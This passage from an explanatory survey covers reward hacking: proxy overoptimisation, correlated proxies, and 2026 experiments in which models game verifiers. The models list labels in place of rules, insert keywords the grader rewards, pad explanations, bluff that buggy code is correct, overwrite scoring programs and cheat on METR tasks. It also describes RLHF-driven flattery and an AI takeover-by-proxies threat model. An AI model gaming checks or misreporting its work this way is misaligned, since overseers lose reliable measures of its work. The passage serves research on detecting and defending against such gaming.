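Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth 10 and an hour of other teaching is worth 15. If test preparation displaced no other teaching, the school should pay a bonus equal to its full value of 10. If each extra hour of test preparation displaces 0.4 hours of other teaching, the best bonus falls to 4, because the lost teaching is worth 6. If it displaces two-thirds of an hour, the best bonus is zero, however accurately the tests measure what they cover. When the measure is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, a bonus that would otherwise be above zero should be smaller.

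This reasoning assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, since otherwise the bonus would have nothing to displace. Similarly, before reinforcement learning, a language model has already learned from human text many useful habits that no reward measures, and training it hard on a narrow reward can displace them. The closest equivalent of a small bonus is to stop training early or to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

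Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another person for a fixed wage. That works when the tasks are separable, but writing a program and making it correct can't be split between two models in this way.

### How a proxy fails as training continues

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

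They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method moved the model from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let d be its square root. For best-of-n, d is about 1.35 when n is 16 and 2.43 when n is 1,000. With the gold score starting at zero, the results fitted two formulas:

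best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)  
reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

α reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

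Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Optimising a larger language model improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same distance.

Normally distributed regressional errors can't explain a falling gold score, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

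The experiment used models based on GPT-3, so its exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems. It also treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so it did not measure any difference between what people approve and what they want. Wen and colleagues later measured part of that difference with human evaluators.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Most proxies are reasonable when designers choose them, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this into their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising an r-correlated proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

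In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp. The traffic already on the motorway speeds up, which raises the average, while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation observed among them gave almost no information about what would happen if cars did.

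Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Measure both gains relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² measures how differently the new policy distributes its time over situations and actions. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that made up a third of the base policy's experience, without changing their relative frequency, χ² is 2. The true gain is then at least 0.19. If those situations made up only a sixth, χ² is 5 and the bound is −0.43, so the new policy may be worse than the old one.

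The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty that grows with χ². The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) in four test environments. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with a χ² penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
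| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The RLHF test follows the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model serves as the true reward, and it reproduces their main finding that unrestrained optimisation does harm. The standard RLHF penalty, based on KL divergence, reached 16.81. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though they thought this might depend on the training settings.

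The choice of what to penalise can matter more than the penalty's formula. RLHF penalises changes in the model's choice of action. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over many doses it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the policy reaches can prevent this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single replies from a chatbot, but can have different effects on agents that take many steps.

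The table reports each method's results at the penalty strength that worked best according to the true reward, but a real designer wouldn't have the true reward to guide that choice. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty prevented disaster but also prevented most of the possible improvement, because the best policies were very different from the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is

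true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the two policies above, this gives 0.20 and −0.40, only slightly better than the earlier bound. The paper reports better worst-case results than the earlier method in five test environments. Designers who know which features the reward depends on can also use the method to find which of those features a policy is most vulnerable to. Neither guarantee covers situations that the base policy never encounters, because a correlation measured elsewhere may not hold in them.

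### Means rewarded as ends

A proxy can reward something people value only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for such a means can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states. The agent usually waits in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then a final goal with a reward of M, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a one-in-fifteen chance of leaving the common state at each step. If it always moves on from the intermediate state to the goal, its true reward averages about 1.12 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives 2 for the intermediate state instead of −1. An agent that stays there gets a proxy reward of 2 per step, while one that moves on averages only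 1.29. Training on the proxy therefore favours staying, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Learning rewards from human comparisons can cause this mistake. Someone comparing two short clips of a game may prefer one because the player is about to reach a key, even though the player hasn't earned anything yet. If the learning algorithm treats this preference as a judgment only of what happened in the clip, it will reward the position near the key. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals each state's expected future benefit, up to a constant. In an earlier experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that had to use a ladder to reach a key stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, collecting the learned reward.

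The problem is worst when the final goal is hard to repeat and the intermediate step is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients first resist a compulsion for a minute, then build up to longer periods. A therapist rewarded for each short success could keep a patient at one minute forever, since a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

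Designers who write intermediate rewards by hand can partly remedy this problem with potential-based shaping. In another early experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it. An equal penalty for moving away would have removed any gain from circling. Potential-based shaping builds rewards on this principle without changing which policy is best. It doesn't fix a learned reward that has already mixed means with ends, and Marklund and colleagues leave open how common such severe failures are outside their example.

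### Does machine learning favour easily measured goals?

Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning will improve people's ability to get what they can measure faster than their ability to get what they can't. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade a voter, because the vote soon shows whether it worked. It is much harder to teach a system to help the voter decide which candidate would be good for him. Similarly, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Christiano expected people to correct bad proxies for a while, with real benefits, but to gradually lose their influence over the future as systems that pursue measurable goals become more powerful than human reasoning.

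In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson objected that economic research on principals and agents doesn't support this pessimism and gives no general reason to expect people to end up worse off because their agents are more capable. *What Can the Principal–Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, reviewed that research and concluded that it provides little support for either position, partly because its models rarely pair a weak principal with a much more capable agent. Holmström and Milgrom's result is compatible with both positions, since a strong incentive on a measured task can do harm, but an employer who notices the harm can weaken the incentive.

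Later evidence fits the narrower part of Christiano's claim. Scores on FrontierMath rose quickly, but the research papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues did not satisfy the original researchers. In a study by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators approved more answers, but not many more of the answers were correct. Neth cites findings that RLHF leads models to flatter and deceive users because users like the results.

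Other evidence suggests that training can also serve goals without an obvious metric. The chat-trained model of Yin and colleagues improved greatly on open-ended requests with a reward model instead of a verifier. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation. However, a better proxy can still omit something important.

Nobody has shown that the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is widening, because that would require a good measure of progress on the hard-to-measure ones. Benchmarks have the same weakness as other proxies, so Neth defends sceptics who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence, since passing may reveal what the test left out. Christiano's prediction that people will gradually lose influence is even harder to check, because he expected the usual signs that things are going well, such as reported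 satisfaction and recorded wealth, to become misleading.

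## How models game concrete tests

Flattery doesn't affect the result of a unit test, and the same answer always gets the same result. But a program checks only what it was written to check, and training reinforces whatever passes. In several experiments from 2026, researchers trained models using graders with known gaps and measured what the models learned.

### Passing without doing the task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to give a rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether an answer gives every train the right label, so it also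 accepts "train 0 goes east", which restates a label instead of giving a rule.

The researchers expose such answers by checking each one again after renaming the trains and cars. Train 0 becomes t1, but its car is still red. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, while the list fails because it doesn't mention t1. An answer that passes the original check but fails the second is a shortcut. The method needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

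GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the paper classes as models without RLVR, produced no shortcuts. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, produced them regularly. Across all models, 40 shortcuts appeared in the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts looked like real rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote a formal rule whose conditions only listed individual cars.

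These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. With the original check, the reward began to exceed the score on the renamed puzzles at about step 250, and Gupta and Joshi put the gap at 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the flaw in the verifier caused the behaviour, though only for one kind of puzzle.

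A check can also measure something accurately but leave out most of the task. The benchmark IFBench adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as including exactly five numbers, and a program checks only the constraint. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro met one such constraint with the reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Judge models gave this reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's reply to the same request without the constraint.

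Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. On average, the constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while reply quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete proxies, training increased a feature that the reward included at the expense of one that it omitted.

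### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random verifier errors mainly slow learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies *systematic* errors, which depend on a feature of the problem or answer other than correctness, such as a keyword or a format. A model can learn to produce the keyword or avoid the format, so the error rate can change during training.

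The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a correct verifier and added one kind of error at a time.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | Rises more slowly, as the model first learns to avoid the format |
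| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls below the level reached with a correct verifier |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the level reached with a correct verifier |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

The two keywords had different effects on accuracy because the model behaved differently with each. It put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and once nearly every answer earned the reward, further training had little effect. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a correct verifier.

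The damage depended on how often the model used the keyword at the start and how much extra reward the keyword brought. A keyword that worked only half the time did not become common. This makes sense if a model can already solve, say, 60 per cent of the problems, because trying to solve them then earns more reward on average than giving a wrong answer with the keyword. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage well, since accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

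Similar collapses can happen even when nobody has deliberately sabotaged the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to approve any answer that began like a piece of reasoning. After training, a model scored by this judge produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its outputs. In another case, a model that could overwrite its scoring program eventually did so in 99.9 per cent of attempts, while solving only 1.2 per cent of the coding problems.

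### Seven faulty verifiers and one exact one

Outside arithmetic, researchers rarely know the true score of every answer a model gives in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where they do. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model must state the decision and the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out which sets of features are enough to settle a decision without including any unnecessary ones.

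The true score combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation includes. Suppose three features settle a decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The explanation includes the whole reason, but only 3/8 of the cited features matter, so it scores about 0.55 out of 1. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives it a score of 1.

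The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven faulty verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every answer in the background. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. The table shows the reward at the end of training and the true score on new cases. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Reward at the end | True score |
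|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only how much of the reason is included | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15 per cent of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Can't distinguish some similar features | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |
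| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 1.00 | 0.865 |

The model exploited the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant citations by padding its explanations, and the average reached 8.6 cited features by the end of one run. With the decision-only verifier, nearly every answer already contained the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The last three verifiers did little harm because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones most of the time, even when their scores were wrong.

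Random misreading did almost as much damage as the sufficiency check. The reward was much noisier than the 15 per cent error rate suggests, because misreading each of ten features at that rate corrupts about 80 per cent of explanations. With a 5 per cent error rate, the true score still reached 0.821. The amount of noise may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that random errors only slow learning.

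Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage. The general pattern held when they repeated the work with other software and models. The sufficiency check did some harm in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the harm was clearly more than chance would explain. But the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

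### When a reward teaches bluffing

Some claims can't be confirmed by any test. A failing input proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a model is rewarded for making such a claim without confirmation. The model looks at a program and answers either "correct", which always earns a reward of b, or "buggy" with an input meant to make the program fail, which earns r if a checker confirms the failure. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still earn b.

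If the model's failing inputs work with probability p, reporting a bug earns p · r on average and bluffing earns b. Honesty should therefore survive when

p · r / b > 1

Before this training, one of the models found working inputs 73.5 per cent of the time. If the reward is 1 for a confirmed bug and 0.8 for answering "correct", reporting a bug yields 0.735 on average. That is about 0.92 times the reward for "correct", so the model should learn to call buggy programs correct. If the reward for "correct" is 0.5, the ratio rises to 1.47 and the model should stay honest.

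The researchers tested this prediction on code, on school maths problems where the model could earn a guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know", and on logic puzzles that stood in for code. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer in at most 20 per cent of cases where bluffing was possible.

When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. Training with a real checker raises p, so the ratio can rise above 1 before bluffing dominates. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery that rewarded bug reports at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent in all four runs with the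 checker, but collapsed in all four lottery runs.

The simple ratio leaves out the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training on these makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones too. The fuller condition is

p · r / b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this pull and p now gives more weight to problems on which the model still gives both answers. The pull is strong early on and fades as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, so some runs dipped towards bluffing before they recovered. Paying much more for bug reports causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct.

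Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a high reward for honest answers until the model gets better at them, then lowering it. On harder logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, this kept three runs at least 67 per cent honest. Runs that used the lower reward throughout fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and none had recovered beyond 47 per cent after 160 steps.

Where both answers can come with proof, a simpler remedy is to reward only proven answers, which kept honesty above 90 per cent on the logic puzzles. Ordinary software tests don't allow this. The bluffing models may still have been able to tell which answer was right. In one set of collapsed runs, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted before training could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity.

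### Does training tolerate errors or amplify them?

Studies seem to disagree about how much verifier errors matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training with correct results, but the uncertainty was larger than that. At 20 per cent, the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

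Reversing a whole group reverses the advantage of every answer in it. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the correct one, so at 20 per cent it still has the right sign and 60 per cent of its correct size. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they point out that their experiment doesn't represent a verifier with permanent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a small language model's predictions of the results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704.

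Real test suites have permanent blind spots, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the effect of these blind spots in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and methods fixed in advance. Two groups of models trained on the same 250 Python problems. One group's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from a newer set with about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same.

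After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained with the extra tests. On new problems, they scored only 0.20 points lower, a gap whose likely upper limit was 0.75 points. The weak tests inflated the reward but did little measurable harm. An audit found that about 48 per cent of the 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the extra tests were wrong programs, so the small difference in scores was not simply due to the extra tests being too strict.

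Zhang argues that training mostly selected mistakes the models already made. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong started near its long-run level and didn't grow, and untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could give different results.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible reason why some errors stay rare and others become dominant. The researchers trained a tiny model on the 64 multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of accepted errors constant.

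Suppose the verifier accepts 17 as an answer to 6 × 7 but rejects it on every other problem. Whenever the model tries 17 on another problem, training makes 17 less likely there. Because the same weights produce every answer, 17 also becomes less likely for 6 × 7. If the verifier instead accepts 17 on all 64 problems, each success makes it more likely on the others. In a simplified version of the theory, a wrong answer becomes more likely when the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it is larger than the model's current pass rate. Training can therefore encourage an error early on and suppress it later, as the pass rate rises.

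Wrong answers initially made up 12.8 per cent of the answers that passed. After training, the share was 2.5 per cent when each accepted error worked on only one problem, and 16.0 per cent when the same error worked on all of them. In the latter case, the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, and half ended below 12.8 per cent. With a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten. When each problem had its own set of weights, the number of problems sharing an error made no difference, as the theory predicts.

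This would fit the conflicting results. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were mostly specific to one problem, while listing the labels works on every train puzzle and "python" worked on every sum. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and results from a model with about 100,000 parameters can't confirm it for large models. Gupta and Joshi's survey supports the broader point that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it.

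### Good work that fails, and scores that depend on the rules

Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. These problems alone make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. The benchmark's tests also accept some wrong solutions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, for 28.5 per cent of the tasks it tried, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong.

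Adding tests to catch more wrong solutions can cause correct ones to be rejected. When language models wrote such tests, 61.9 per cent were defective and rejected even the official solution. Maths checkers can also reject correct answers because of their formatting. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of correct answers that had been rewritten in a mathematically identical form. Models learn to work around such rejections during training. For example, one model started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

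Even with sound tests, a score can depend on what counts as passing. METR (2026) used its suite of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. It normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

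METR also tried discarding the attempts in which the model cheated. According to Research & Development World, this gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Anyone can check that a program passed its tests, but deciding whether the model cheated takes judgement, and in this case that judgement changed the result more than twentyfold.

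### From gaming a test to other misbehaviour

Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned much more broadly. Zhang suggests that this effect may depend on whether the model's behaviour amounts to cheating. Overwriting the tests is cheating, while making an honest mistake that the tests happen to miss is not. Zhang's experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, two verifiers with the same error rate could have very different effects on a model's character.

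Gaming can also pass from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from another model's worked answers, only 1.2 per cent of which involved hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

The padding that Arunkumar and colleagues observed carried over to new tasks. When they asked the model trained on the sufficiency check to explain decisions under real, public access policies, it still cited nearly every feature. Many features mattered in those policies, so padding lowered its score only slightly, and it got the highest overall score of any version tested. Choosing a model by overall score alone would therefore have favored the one that padded its explanations.

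Concern with scoring has also appeared outside controlled experiments. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents involved in a real security incident seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their evaluation scored them.

### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can look for a verifier's mistakes before a model exploits them. As Moya and colleagues proved, developers can't tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong, so they need an outside source of correct answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) borrows a software testing technique called *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of awkward inputs. Ray generates wrong answers of known types, such as a reply that mentions the right number but ends with a different one, and counts how many the verifier accepts.

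A deliberately careless maths checker accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23 per cent, and stricter number matching cut it to zero. A code checker accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, and 26 per cent once it stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value. Hidden tests cut this to zero. Both zeros cover only the mistakes Ray thought to generate, and the study didn't train a language model with the repaired checkers.

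Zhang tested a similar audit against real training. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem from the model and ran them through both the original tests and a better set. Training later rewarded wrong answers on largely the same problems where wrong answers had passed the original tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewarded errors. The audit requires a better set of tests, but a developer can run it on a sample even if those tests are too slow for training.

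Which errors are repaired first can matter as much as how many are repaired. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Li and colleagues recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives on many problems.

Developers can also add the missing part of the goal to the reward. Yoon and colleagues wanted replies that met the constraint and still answered the request. Their method, CALIF, measures how probable a reply would be for the original model if the request had no constraint. A reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be very improbable. Rewarding probability alone led to repetitive text, so CALIF gives a bonus only when the probability falls within a range set by two of the original model's replies, one written with the constraint and one without. A reply above that range gets no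 reward. Average quality stayed at 4.59 out of 10, compared with 2.96 under ordinary training, but the constraint score rose only to 34.6, compared with 44.9 under ordinary training.

Other defences work during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with a correct one. Using the correct verifier every ten steps turned a stalled run into a slow one, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the keyword. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. It then accepted an average of 42 wrong answers per training run, down from 655, and no run collapsed. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

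Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No defence in their survey had been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

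## Turning an abstract goal into checkable criteria

To repair a faulty verifier, someone has to know which answers it should accept. We can reasonably assume someone does for arithmetic. For an abstract goal such as good medical advice, designers first have to choose observable facts that would count as evidence of success, then check whether those facts measure what they want. Social scientists have long dealt with this problem because they can't directly observe intelligence or political ideology.

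### Constructs and their indicators

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies methods from the social sciences to computer systems. A *construct* is an abstraction that people can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. Researchers *operationalise* a construct by modelling it as a latent variable and stating how it relates to observable indicators that they choose. The simplest way to operationalise socioeconomic status is to use income alone, but this underestimates the status of a wealthy artist with a low income.

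The errors in a measurement matter as much as the choice of indicator. As with a verifier, random errors tend to cancel out but systematic ones don't. For example, the average height people report on dating websites is higher than their true average, because both men and women exaggerate.

A measurement is *reliable* if it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. A model based on pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the measurements are meaningful and useful. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and researchers have to support it with several kinds of evidence.

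| Aspect of validity | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A good teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Do the indicators cover the construct and nothing else? | Arrests stand in for crimes, although some arrests are false and some crimes lead to none |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with established measures? | A teacher gets a low score but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
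| Discriminant | Do the results track some other construct? | Health costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the measure left out? | Patients with the same predicted costs are not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support what researchers expect of the construct? | Students with low incomes but wealthy families are unusually healthy for their supposed status |
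| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Sick patients miss out on extra care |

Some of these tests can give false reassurance. For example, two crime-risk scores that both count arrests will agree with each other, even though both share the flaw of counting arrests rather than crimes.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Three of the problems in the table come from one case. American healthcare providers use algorithms to choose which patients with complex health problems will receive additional resources through special programmes. The algorithms' designers assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and many also assume that these are the patients whose care will cost the most. This lets them predict costs instead of benefit, which is easier because past costs are on record and help predict future ones.

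Health care costs depend on access to care as well as on health. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18 per cent of the patients one algorithm selected using predicted costs were Black. Jacobs and Wallach might have expected the opposite, given the large racial disparities in American health. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, so patients with the same predicted costs differed in how ill they were.

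Suppose two patients have the same three chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $5,000. If the programme admits everyone with predicted costs above $10,000, it will admit only the first patient, even if the algorithm predicts both costs perfectly. More data about costs wouldn't fix this, but training the algorithm to predict the number of chronic illnesses would, because it would then rank the two patients equally.

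The usual test in machine learning, how well a model predicts cases it hasn't seen, would miss this problem. It measures how well the algorithm predicts costs, but the mistake was to treat costs as needs. The algorithm could also do harm without anyone gaming it. A new target needs the same scrutiny, because a count of illnesses includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and a patient who can't get appointments may have others.

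### How a rubric becomes a reward

Health needs have some obvious indicators, but an answer to an open-ended question can be good in many ways. Teachers have long marked essays with a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and developers now use rubrics to train language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, describes a good rubric as one whose criteria are explicit, organised, separate from one another and possible to check independently.

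In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own criteria, each with a weight. A judge model reads the answer and decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = [ Σ₊ wₖ · gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, which describe things the answer should do. Σ₋ adds up those with negative weights, which describe faults. The answer therefore earns points for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

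The following rubric comes from a dataset that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, created for medical questions. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Suppose a model answers: "The full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours." (The 40 is his base deficit, a measure of how acidic his blood is, and mEq is a unit of dose.)

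| Criterion, in short | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | No | 0 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | No | 0 |
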